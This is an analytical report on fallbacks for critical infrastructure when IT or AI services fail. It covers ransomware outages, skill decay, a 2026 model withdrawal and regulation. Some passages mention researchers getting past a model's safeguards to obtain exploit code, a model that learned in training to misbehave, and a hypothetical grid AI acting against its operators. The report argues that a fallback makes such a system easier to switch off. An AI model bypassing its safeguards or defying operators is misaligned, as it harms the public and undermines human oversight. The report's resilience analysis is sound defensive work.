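Surviving backups mainly affect how soon the computers return. A small American radiotherapy department with a clean backup recovered its treatment records in two days, while Ireland's health service needed 130 days even with a decryption key, though the difference in size could explain much of that gap. Operators cannot count on having a usable backup. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) found reports of restoration from backup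 in only 77 of 374 attacks, and the share fell from 35% in 2016 to 14% in 2021. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2024* put the median recovery cost at $750,000 for organisations whose backups the attackers had compromised, twice the median for the others.

How hard an operator tries to work by hand depends partly on how long it expects the repair to take. Colonial's 13% partly reflects a decision to put people on the repair, so it understates what the company could have done by hand in a month. But a long outage doesn't create a fallback by itself, and JLR went five weeks without building a car. Ukraine's crews left for the substations long before anyone could have known that restoring remote control would take over two months.

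The cases also can't show how much time a plan for losing all systems would have saved, because most victims of the largest failures didn't have one. Maersk had none. According to The Stack, Ireland's health service had a recovery plan only for its directory of users and machines, and none for a wide-scale ransomware attack.

On this evidence, the kind of work matters most, because it determines whether people can keep up at all. If they can, current offline records probably make the biggest difference in the first week, and they are also the cheapest item on the list. The evidence for the effect of offline records is weaker, since it comes largely from one company.

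### How long outages usually last

Seventeen cases are too few to show what is typical. The best larger collection, by Neprash and colleagues, covers 374 attacks on American healthcare organisations. Of these, 166 disrupted care, and they could find a duration for 99 of those. They counted from the attack to the date the organisation had fully restored its operations.

| Length of disruption | Attacks | Share of the 99 |
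|---|---|---|
| Under 1 week | 39 | 39% |
| 1–2 weeks | 28 | 28% |
| 2–4 weeks | 16 | 16% |
| Over 4 weeks | 16 | 16% |

The mean outage lasted 15.8 days, but the median falls in the second week, so a minority of very long outages pulls the mean up. Vermont's outage, at four weeks, was longer than most, and Ireland's, at four months, was among the longest. The collection also includes clinics and dental practices, which have fewer systems to rebuild than a hospital.

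The share of disruptions lasting more than four weeks could change a good deal if the 67 missing durations were known. It would drop to 10% if all 67 disruptions ended within four weeks and rise to 50% if they all lasted longer. The true share is presumably nearer 10%, because long outages attract more reporting.

A later count by the research company Comparitech is consistent with this. It covered 654 attacks on American healthcare organisations from 2018 to 2024 and found an average of more than 17 days of downtime, with a peak of 27 days in 2022 (Becker's Hospital Review's *Ransomware attacks cost healthcare $21.9B in downtime*).

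Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025* (2025) reports faster recovery, with 58% of healthcare victims recovering within a week, up from 21% the year before. The figures come from a survey, and Sophos sells security products. Hospitals may have improved, but a near-tripling in one year looks more like a change in who responded or what they counted as recovery.

None of these collections measures manual output, but they help with the digital restoration column. For American healthcare, they suggest planning for two weeks but keeping enough paper and staff for more than four.

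### Whose recoveries get recorded

Severe attacks get more coverage than mild ones, so people who learn about hospital outages from the news will overestimate the harm the average one does. McGlave and colleagues looked separately at the 31 hospital attacks, out of 74, for which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. In-hospital deaths among patients already admitted rose by 36–55% in those attacks, compared with 21–36% across all 74.

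Among the severe cases, however, good recoveries are more likely to be publicized. Executives from Maersk and Hydro have spoken about theirs at conferences for years, while few managers volunteer to describe a bad one. KFF Health News' *What One Hospital's Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients* describes a less famous victim, Johnson Memorial, which took nearly six months to resume near-normal operations, longer than Ireland's whole health service needed to restore 99% of its applications. Neprash and colleagues note that some medical practices have closed permanently rather than try to restore their systems, so they have no recovery time to include in an average.

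Companies also choose which figures to give and how to describe them. On 27 March 2019, Hydro said that its three larger extrusion units were "approaching normal levels" and that Extruded Solutions as a whole was at 70–80%. Building Systems was at 20% and accounted for about 5% of the volume, so the larger units must have been at roughly 73–83%, although a reader who saw only the phrase might have assumed 95%. Companies also revise their estimates after publishing them. Hydro first put the attack's cost in that quarter at 400–450 million kroner, then cut this to 300–350 million in its full report. Neither example suggests bad faith, and Hydro was unusually open. Most of the other companies published less information that could be checked.

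The victims also had a lot of help. Deloitte sent people to Maersk, customs officers waited for its paperwork, and the US Department of Energy helped Colonial decide where fuel should go. Attacked hospitals relied partly on nearby hospitals to take their patients. McGlave and colleagues found that ambulance arrivals fell by 26% in the first week, and that the whole drop in admissions came from unplanned ones.

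In nearly all the cases, people could still make phone calls. Maersk, Vermont and Ireland lost their office lines, but mobile networks kept working. Irish health staff used mobiles and fax machines, according to RTÉ, and Asahi took orders by telephone and fax. The two-to-seven-day range for improvised work would be far too optimistic if public telephone networks were also down.

### When many operators fail at once

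The July 2024 CrowdStrike failure is the closest case to a natural experiment because it disrupted 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with usable data, about a third, on the same day. Among services with a known recovery time, 58% were back within six hours and 8% were out for more than 48 hours, according to *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*.

That encouraging result came under favorable conditions. Every affected organization had the same fault, CrowdStrike identified it within hours, and a hospital's own technicians could apply the fix. After a ransomware attack, specialists have to investigate each network separately before anyone can trust it again.

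Those specialists have been scarce even without a mass failure. NBC News' *'Barely able to keep up'* (July 2021) reported that some response companies could not help every newly hacked victim, and an opinion article in Fortune (2022) made the same complaint. Neither gives the number of teams or the average wait, and there seems to be no published estimate of how much longer recovery would take if, say, a hundred utilities needed help in the same week.

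As an extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose 100 operators each need an outside team for three weeks, and 20 teams are available. The teams would help the operators in five groups of 20, so the last group would wait twelve weeks for help and recover after fifteen. The average operator would recover after nine weeks instead of three. Hydro and Asahi kept manual work going for between six and nine weeks, so the last two groups would have to work manually for longer than either company did.

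Some operators would manage without a team, which would shorten the queue, but equipment shortages could lengthen it. Borrowing spares from other companies works if three distributors in one country need them, but much less well if every potential lender has the same broken device.

Neighbouring hospitals would also stop being a fallback if many were hit at once. In a hypothetical city with five hospitals of equal size, each hospital attacked turns away 20% of its patients. If one is hit, the other four each take 5% more patients than usual, which they could probably absorb. If three are hit, the remaining two each have to take 30% more. If all five are hit, a fifth of the city's patients have nowhere nearby to go. This is also an extrapolation, but the 20% is close to the fall measured in the first week of a real attack, and CrowdStrike's update reached a third of hospitals in one morning.

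According to TechInformed, CISA told operators in its 2026 guidance to assume that telecommunications, internet access, vendors and service providers may all be unreliable, and to prepare to run in isolation for weeks to months. None of the cases in the table involved all of these conditions at once.

Exercises could supply some of the missing times. GridEx VIII, which NERC and E-ISAC ran for the North American grid in November 2025, combined play across many organisations with a tabletop discussion for executives. The American Public Power Association reports that another GridEx will follow in 2027. Participants in a tabletop can discover that two companies rely on the same contractor, but they can't measure how long a crew would take to drive to forty substations, because a tabletop involves only discussion.

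When large companies and US officials rehearsed a major cyberattack in 2024, the participating organisations were already among the best resourced in the country, according to Axios' *Major companies put U.S. cyber defenses to the test in simulated attack* (2024). Many utilities, especially municipal ones, lack the money or staff to respond in the same way. In a real shortage of outside teams, these utilities would need the help most and be least able to outbid others for it.

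## What changes when the failed system is an AI

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, switched off its two most advanced models to comply with a US government order. Most customers waited 19 days to get them back, but could use Anthropic's older models in the meantime. Maersk and Jaguar Land Rover had no such substitute for the systems they lost. But if no other model can do the work, an operator needs people who can, and it may have laid them off years earlier.

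### Four ways to lose an AI service

Most operators use an AI model over the internet, on computers owned by its provider or a cloud company. They can lose it if the provider has an outage, if a government or a contract dispute ends their access, if someone finds a fault serious enough to justify a shutdown, or if the computers running the model fail.

The big outages of 2025 lasted hours. On 10 June, a routine update cut some of OpenAI's servers off from its network, and many users of ChatGPT and of the company's service for software developers got errors for more than ten hours. Late on 19 October, a fault began in the Virginia data centres of Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers to other companies. It disrupted customers for about fourteen and a half hours and took down the AI search company Perplexity. A fire could put a data centre out of action for much longer, since the owner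 would have to replace equipment as well as restart it.

Legal withdrawals can last for weeks or have no end date. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic asked a federal appeals court to suspend the label, and the dispute was still going on when the June order came.

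A fault in the model itself may be the hardest to repair. After a ransomware attack, technicians look for a backup from before the attackers got in. But if a model learned to misbehave during training, every copy has the same fault, including the backups. The provider has to return to an older model, put a filter around the faulty one, or train it again. Similarly, the backup at NATS failed in 2023 because it ran the same software as the main system.

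### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The June withdrawal followed a legal order, but it began with a reported fault. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to a small group of cyber defence partners. Amazon researchers then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one.

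The government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals, in the United States and abroad, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the withdrawal | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 0 | Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | 14 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
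| 30 June | 18 | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | 19 | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services worldwide |

The partial return in the second row followed a letter from the Commerce Secretary to Anthropic naming the organisations that no longer needed a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. An operator's recovery time therefore depended partly on whether the letter named it.

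The model that returned was also slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Anthropic's system passed those to an older model, Opus 4.8. An operator that had tuned its work to the original Fable 5 would have needed to retest everything before treating the service as restored.

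In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the consultancy Gartner judged the immediate damage limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few organisations could have come to depend on it in that time. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, by the content-management software company Cosmic, says that agents rerouted to Opus 4.8 during the suspension would stay on that model until customers switched them back by hand. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions, though some may have objected on principle rather than because their own work had stopped.

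Withdrawing a model after a year of business use would have been a harder test, because some businesses would have built processes that the older models could not run.

### Replacing one model with another

Companies have good reason to rely on a second model instead of a manual fallback. A company can't keep a spare container terminal, but it can have accounts with two AI providers and send its requests to whichever is working. If it has tested this arrangement, it can switch in minutes. No manual fallback in the earlier cases restored full output that quickly.

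When an operator has not prepared, testing takes up most of the time needed to switch models. The second model may read instructions differently, return its answers in another format, or make mistakes where the first one did not. Suppose a water company will accept no more than one serious error in 1,000 decisions. To be about 95% confident that the second model meets that standard, the company needs to test it on roughly 3,000 cases and find no serious errors. If an engineer takes two minutes to check each case, that is 100 hours of work, or ten hours for a team of ten. A company could switch sooner by skipping the tests, but it would then be running a public service on a model it had never tried in that job.

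Gartner advised companies affected by the June withdrawal to choose a substitute for each task instead of accepting the provider's automatic one, and to pause work that could not tolerate lower quality. It also warned that some processes that had been valuable only because they used the most capable model might have to "fail back" to humans.

Two models may also rely on the same equipment. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects a large share of web traffic, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Cloudflare restored most traffic in about three hours and full service in just under six. Customers who had paid for both services in case one failed could have lost both. An operator can avoid this problem by running a downloadable model on its own computers, if it has suitable machines and people to maintain them.

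Spare capacity is another limit. Suppose, hypothetically, that three providers each have 100 units of computing capacity and use 80. If one fails, the other two have only 40 spare units for its 80 units of work. Half of that work could not be moved, even if every customer had tested the switch, unless the remaining providers made room by slowing their less urgent work. The neighbouring hospitals in the earlier example would run out of beds for the same reason.

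A fault or an order can also affect several models at once. When Anthropic investigated Amazon's report, it found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic cited this as evidence that Fable 5 was not unusually dangerous. The finding also means that an order against every model that could do the same would have removed the obvious substitutes for Fable 5.

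The June order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to an article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security. The article says such controls could apply to a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or to the dangerous content it can produce. A rule about content would be much more likely to cover several companies' models.

In June, a company that wanted to replace Anthropic's newest model with OpenAI's could not necessarily do so. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI confirmed it would release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. In August, the administration reportedly finished an unpublished framework for "covered frontier models" in general, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto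 Licensing System* calls voluntary in name only.

Even so, an order of this kind would probably leave older models available, as the June order did. The operator would then have a less capable model rather than none. That is tolerable if an older model once did the job, but it doesn't help if only the newest models can do the work.

Switching to a second model is therefore the best first response when one provider fails or one model becomes unavailable. It helps much less when shared networks fail or a whole class of models is restricted, and in those cases the operator needs people to do the work.

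### Skills that people stop using

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people who only monitor an automatic system get little practice at the work itself, yet have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is hardest. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never have to intervene.

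*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined earlier experiments on people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then score lower than about 92% of the group did before the break. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

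Airline pilots show a similar pattern. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed the automation step by step. Even pilots who seldom flew by hand could still handle the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out what to do next, and noticing a failed instrument. This is discouraging for operators that use AI, because they mostly use it for judgement and planning, the skills that seem to fade faster.

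The best-known evidence about AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

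All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. But the comparison was not randomised, and the patients differed before and after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doubts that statistical adjustment removed all the differences, and points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. Doctors who spent less time looking would have found fewer adenomas even if their skill had not changed.

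A weaker objection is that the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers hard to reconcile with real skill loss. The average and the detection rate both fell by about a fifth, the average from 0.54 to 0.43, so the two results agree, although the fall in the average is less certain. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level, so the doctors may have been missing mainly the less serious ones.

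A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The trial counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

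| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' detection rate was higher after AI, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor had done each examination, so it is not evidence that they had learned from AI. Three doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower is outside that range. However, the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, in which case working without it again would have made little difference.

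The two trials also tested doctors at different stages of working without AI. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their results are closer to the first day of an outage. The Norwegians had stopped using it, so their results are closer to what happens after months of manual work. Both results could be right if doctors who lose their AI do worse at first and then recover, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical evidence and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting such losses are. *Brainrot* (2026) summarizes the Polish study too confidently as showing that AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability to do their work.

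Laboratory experiments also suggest that staff will work poorly at first when an AI fails. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading tasks. Those who had AI help for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. They had probably got used to making less effort, since 15 minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic. A supervisor could perhaps correct that within a shift.

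Managers may overestimate how much work their staff can do without the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. This gap is weak evidence that AI help reduced skill, because weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The more useful finding is that people's speed with AI overstated how well they would do without it. To know its manual output, an operator has to measure it with the AI switched off.

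Refresher training assumes that staff once had the skill, but newer staff may never have acquired it. *Brainrot* summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice software engineers worked with or without AI. Those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it. But in a small Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI did better in later examinations. The results may differ because the colonoscopy system points at something the trainee can then examine, while a coding assistant can supply the finished answer.

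### Staff who are no longer there

An operator can refresh a rusty skill in days or weeks, but it can't give refresher training to someone who left three years ago. To see how the two problems combine, let s be the share of the former manual staff who are still employed, k their speed as a share of what it used to be, and g the present workload as a multiple of the old one. The manual output level is then at most

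m = s × k ÷ g

Suppose the fuel depot once had ten clerks and now uses AI to take orders and schedule trucks. It has kept four clerks, who work by hand at 80% of their old speed, and orders have grown by half. By hand it can manage 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or 21% of normal output. Refresher training would raise that only to 27%. Bringing back six fully trained clerks as well would raise it to 67%, which still falls short because the depot now handles more orders than ten people ever did. Some AI systems will take on so much work that no realistic number of staff could do it by hand, as with British flight plans.

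National employment figures can hide this problem. Suppose a country has 20 call-centre companies of equal size, and chatbots cut the total number of agents by 5%. If each company has let one agent in 20 go, their fallbacks are hardly weaker. But if one company has replaced all its agents and the others have kept theirs, that company has nobody to take calls when its chatbot fails. It might be able to rehire some former agents, whose general skills should have lasted, but they would have to learn its current products and rules.

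Specialists take much longer to replace, as colonoscopy training illustrates. Hospitals still need doctors to do colonoscopies, so the example only shows what could happen if hospitals one day let most of those doctors go. Pedersen and colleagues cite one study in which trainees' detection rates stopped changing after an initial 300 colonoscopies, and another that set the thresholds for adequate detection at 325 in male patients and 539 in female patients. After medical school, a trainee who does five colonoscopies a week for 44 weeks a year would reach 300 in about 16 months and 539 in about 29.

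The number of remaining experts also limits how many people can train at once. If a region needs 20 of these doctors, has five left, and each can supervise one trainee at a time, the number doubles with each round of training. Getting from five to 20 takes two rounds, which would last from about two years and eight months to almost five years. Extra funding would do little to shorten this unless the region could hire trained doctors from elsewhere, and after a widespread AI failure other regions would be trying to hire them too.

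A recruit who needs 16 months of training can't help in an outage of six to nine weeks, like Hydro's or Asahi's, so an organization has to rely on the specialists it already employs and any former ones it can call back. Hydro had retired workers it could call back, but Colonial was already losing the last of its manual operators.

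## Whether to require a fallback for AI-dependent infrastructure

An operator that has let its specialists go can't train replacements during an outage, so its fallback has to exist before the AI fails. American and European laws require some operators to plan for losing their computers, but rarely specify how much of the service must continue. Since October 2025, the Australian government has gone further in its advice, telling operators of essential services to prepare to run for three months with their vital equipment cut off from outside networks, including any AI model they reach over the internet.

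### What the law requires now

US pipeline companies must test a communication plan for manual operation every year, a rule that was at issue in the Colonial case. The security rule of HIPAA, the US health-data law, requires hospitals to have an "emergency mode operation plan". According to eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, this plan has to cover only the processes that keep electronic health data secure. The US health department, HHS (2018), describes it the same way. A hospital could therefore satisfy this clause without planning how to treat patients when its computers are down, or even keeping paper order forms.

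Testing the plan is "addressable", which means a hospital may leave it out if it documents why testing would not be reasonable and appropriate. It must then adopt an equivalent measure if that would be reasonable and appropriate.

In January 2025, the department proposed making every part of the rule mandatory and adding tests of backup and recovery. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, report that the target date for a decision has slipped from May 2026 to July 2027. The proposal would also require written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours, according to Bright Defense's *HIPAA Rule Rewrite Puts Cyber Controls On The Clock*. The Vermont hospital needed 28 days to restore its records, so a hospital could have such procedures and still miss the target by weeks. The procedures would also cover only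 how to restore the computers, not how to care for patients in the meantime.

The standards of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, require a hospital to analyse its hazards, including cyberattacks, have continuity and disaster recovery plans, and train its staff, according to *Joint Commission Issues Sentinel Event Alert on Cybersecurity in Health Care*, by the law firm Quarles. The commission also advises, but does not require, hospitals to prepare to have life- and safety-critical technology offline "for four weeks or longer". This figure, its best known, comes from an August 2023 alert quoted in HealthITSecurity's *Joint Commission Releases Guidance on Preserving Patient Safety After Cyberattack*. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association (2023), who advised on the alert, said hospitals needed "clinical continuity" for up to four weeks as well as business continuity.

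Four weeks is a sensible period to prepare for, because about five out of six of the American healthcare disruptions with a known length lasted no longer than that.

European financial firms have stricter duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest must include cyberattacks and switches to backup systems in the tests, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *ICT risk management*. A firm that relies on an outside technology company for a critical function also needs a tested plan for leaving that provider. It must be able to move the work to another provider or bring it back in-house without disrupting its business, according to the official text on EUR-Lex.

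A bank that runs a critical function on an outside AI model would presumably need such a plan. But DORA relies partly on contracts that require the old provider to continue its service during a transition period. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off all users of its newest models to comply with a government order, and such a contract would not have kept the models available.

DORA's technical standards set a recovery deadline for a few firms. A central counterparty, which stands between the buyer and seller in financial trades, must be able to recover its critical functions within two hours, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Components of the ICT business continuity policy* (2024). It also needs a second processing site with a different geographical risk profile. Distance protects against a flood or a power cut, but less well against faulty software installed at both sites. Britain's flight-planning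 backup failed within seconds of the main system because both ran the same faulty software.

Other EU rules are vaguer. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires "business continuity, such as backup management and disaster recovery" (Springlex, 2022). According to a recital in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* (2022), cybersecurity measures should be consistent with a companion directive on the resilience of critical entities. More detailed NIS2 rules apply to cloud and data-centre companies, so they cover many of the computers on which AI models run (EUR-Lex, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690*, 2024).

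The EU's AI Act gives limited guidance on this question. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, lets developers make high-risk AI systems robust by building in spare or duplicate components, and mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as one option. These plans are optional and concern the AI system rather than the service that depends on it. *Recital 75*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains fail-safe plans as ways for a system to interrupt its operation safely. A water company could have an AI that stops safely and still have no way to pump water without it.

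Article 15 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. It will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* lists critical infrastructure among the stand-alone systems, which originally had a deadline of August 2026. The law firm Cooley says the regulation that postponed this deadline took effect on 27 July 2026.

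### Three months without outside networks

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, launched CI Fortify in October 2025, seven months before CISA started the American version. In its original guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) asks operators to be able to isolate vital equipment for three months while keeping critical services going, and to completely rebuild that equipment if an attacker gets in anyway. It warns that isolation "will break businesses processes" and that staff will probably have to manually do any automated job that crosses the isolation boundary.

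In its version, launched on 5 May 2026, CISA asks operators to prepare for weeks to months of isolated operation and to assume that attackers already have some access to their OT. CISA also advises them to practise the "transition to manual" in case isolation fails, as quoted in Cybersecurity Dive. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) lists related programmes in Britain and Canada.

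The joint guide published in July 2026 (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) explains how to prepare. An operator first identifies the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver its critical service. It then identifies its critical customers, such as military bases and other essential services, and sets a target for what they need, in megawatts or gallons of water a day. Next, it groups its systems by how critical and exposed they are, maps every connection to the vital ones, and builds points where it can cut those connections.

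Operators can cut the connections in stages. In the guide's example, an imaginary electricity transmission company first blocks remote workers' access to its OT, then remote access from its own premises. Next it cuts the links between OT and non-OT systems, then the less important links to other OT networks. Finally, it isolates its vital systems completely. The guide recommends testing all vital systems, because testing only some may miss something they all depend on. It also recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan.

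An operator would lose access to any AI model in a distant data centre by the third stage. One that followed the advice could therefore run its vital equipment without cloud AI for weeks or months. But an AI running on a computer inside the isolated network would keep working, so passing an isolation test would not show that the operator could manage without it. CI Fortify also concentrates on physical equipment. Hydro's presses and Asahi's breweries still worked when the companies lost their order-handling systems, and losing an AI that took orders could cause the same trouble.

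The July guide says complete isolation may be impractical for operators with widely scattered sites or services that need the internet. It also says isolation creates risks, because isolated systems miss security updates and staff have to transfer data on portable drives that may be infected.

None of this guidance is binding, and CISA's help is limited. The agency has begun assessing a few operators in a pilot, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that layoffs and departures have hit its regional offices hard. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in a client alert, *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), that regulators, insurers and courts may still judge operators against the guidance after a failure. The firm sells advice on such disputes, but its reasoning is plausible, since an operator that ignored published federal guidance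 would find it awkward to explain why.

### Advice on AI in control systems

The closest official advice on AI failures is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published on 3 December 2025 with the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and others (NSA, 2025). It tells operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to "traditional automation or manual" operation. It also tells them to decide in advance how poor the AI's output has to be before they stop using it, and to plan how to bypass or replace it. The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

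Traditional automation is a useful fallback between AI control and fully manual operation. Suppose a water plant uses AI to adjust its chemical doses every few minutes. If the AI fails, an ordinary controller could hold the doses at safe fixed settings while a technician tests the water every hour. The plant might waste some chemicals, but it would need far fewer people than if staff worked every valve by hand. This works only if the plant has kept the old controller and somebody still knows the settings.

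The guidance, which is voluntary, also advises operators to negotiate with suppliers for control over when AI features are on, and to ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection. Operators have the most bargaining power on these points before they buy.

The table compares these rules and guidelines by the four things an inspector would need in order to test a fallback.

| Rule or advice | Binding | Minimum output | Deadline | Endurance | Testing |
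|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-data rule | Yes | None | None | None | Optional, with reasons |
| Joint Commission alert, 2023 | No | None | None | Four weeks or longer | Frequent drills |
| DORA, most financial firms | Yes | None | Set by the firm | Set by the firm | Yearly |
| DORA, central counterparties | Yes | Critical functions | 2 hours | Set by the firm | Yearly |
| NIS2 | Yes | None | None | None | No fixed frequency |
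| AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 | None | None | None | No fixed frequency |
| CI Fortify, Australia | No | Set by the operator | None | 3 months | Periodic |
| CI Fortify, United States | No | Set by the operator | None | Weeks to months | Drills |
| AI in OT, 2025 | No | None | None | None | No fixed frequency |

### Who suffers and who pays

The first argument for a legal requirement is that outages harm people who had no say in the technology. A patient arriving by ambulance doesn't choose the hospital's software, and a household that dislikes how its water company controls the pumps can't switch to another. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover affected more than 5,000 organisations, most of which had no influence over the carmaker's network.

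But many customers have a choice. Asahi's drinkers could buy Kirin, and TNT's customers could send their parcels with another company, so these firms lose business after a bad outage even if no regulator steps in. This argument for a requirement is therefore much stronger for hospitals, water, electricity and air traffic control than for breweries. Customers may also prefer lower bills to a fallback they might never need. Regulators already make that kind of decision for them when they set standards for power cuts or water pressure.

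There is reason to think operators would spend too little on fallbacks without a requirement, because an operator compares the cost with its own losses, and much of an outage's harm falls on others. Maersk, Colonial and Ireland's health service all lacked a plan for the failure they eventually had. In a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social, Winebrenner, an executive at the security company Elisity, says most operators can't list the third parties they depend on. He has an interest in saying so because Elisity sells security products, but Ireland's health service had no current list of its own applications.

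An operator may have good reason to go without a fallback. The independent panel that reviewed the British flight-plan failure accepted that keeping enough staff to do most of the work by hand would cost too much. Crowell & Moring suggests that fear of lawsuits and higher insurance premiums may push operators to prepare.

Those pressures work poorly when many operators fail together. According to the July guide, operators in a crisis would compete for suppliers, fuel, chemicals and incident responders. An operator that can keep going by hand for a month can let others have the repair teams first, but it earns nothing for doing so and has little reason to pay for the extra endurance. I expect underinvestment to be worst here, although nobody has measured it.

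### Being able to switch an AI off

The remaining argument is specific to AI. Suppose officials suspect that an AI system helping to run a power grid has become dangerous, perhaps because it is acting against its operators' instructions. If the grid can't run without the system, ordering it off would cause a blackout, so officials would have good reason to leave it running while they waited for stronger evidence.

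A short calculation shows how a fallback changes that decision. Let p be the chance that the system will cause serious harm if it stays on, H the size of the harm, and C the cost of losing the service. Switching off is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C, so officials should act once p exceeds C ÷ H. A fallback that preserves a share m of the service lowers the threshold to

(1 − m) × C ÷ H

If the harm would cost $50 billion and the lost service $5 billion (both invented figures), officials would need to think the chance of harm was above 10% before shutting the system down. If a fallback preserved 60% of the service, the shutdown would cost $2 billion and the threshold would fall to 4%. Colonial's chief executive stopped his pipeline over what he called a one percent chance that attackers could reach its controls. He could do that because a pipeline, unlike an intensive care unit, can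 stand idle for a few days.

The December 2025 guidance gives practical advice on bypassing AI systems and keeping the ability to switch them off, but it deals mainly with faults and cyberattacks.

Officials might not need to switch off everything. The June 2026 order left Anthropic's older models running, although that would not help if the older models had the same fault. A fallback in one industry would hardly reduce the total cost of a shutdown if a dozen other industries still stopped. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely such an emergency is.

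The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to services that can't run without a particular AI system or closely related ones. Few organisations could have depended on Fable 5 after three days. The argument is therefore mostly about when to require a fallback. Keeping one costs least while the old controllers are still in place and the people who used them are still on staff.

### When manual work is the wrong remedy

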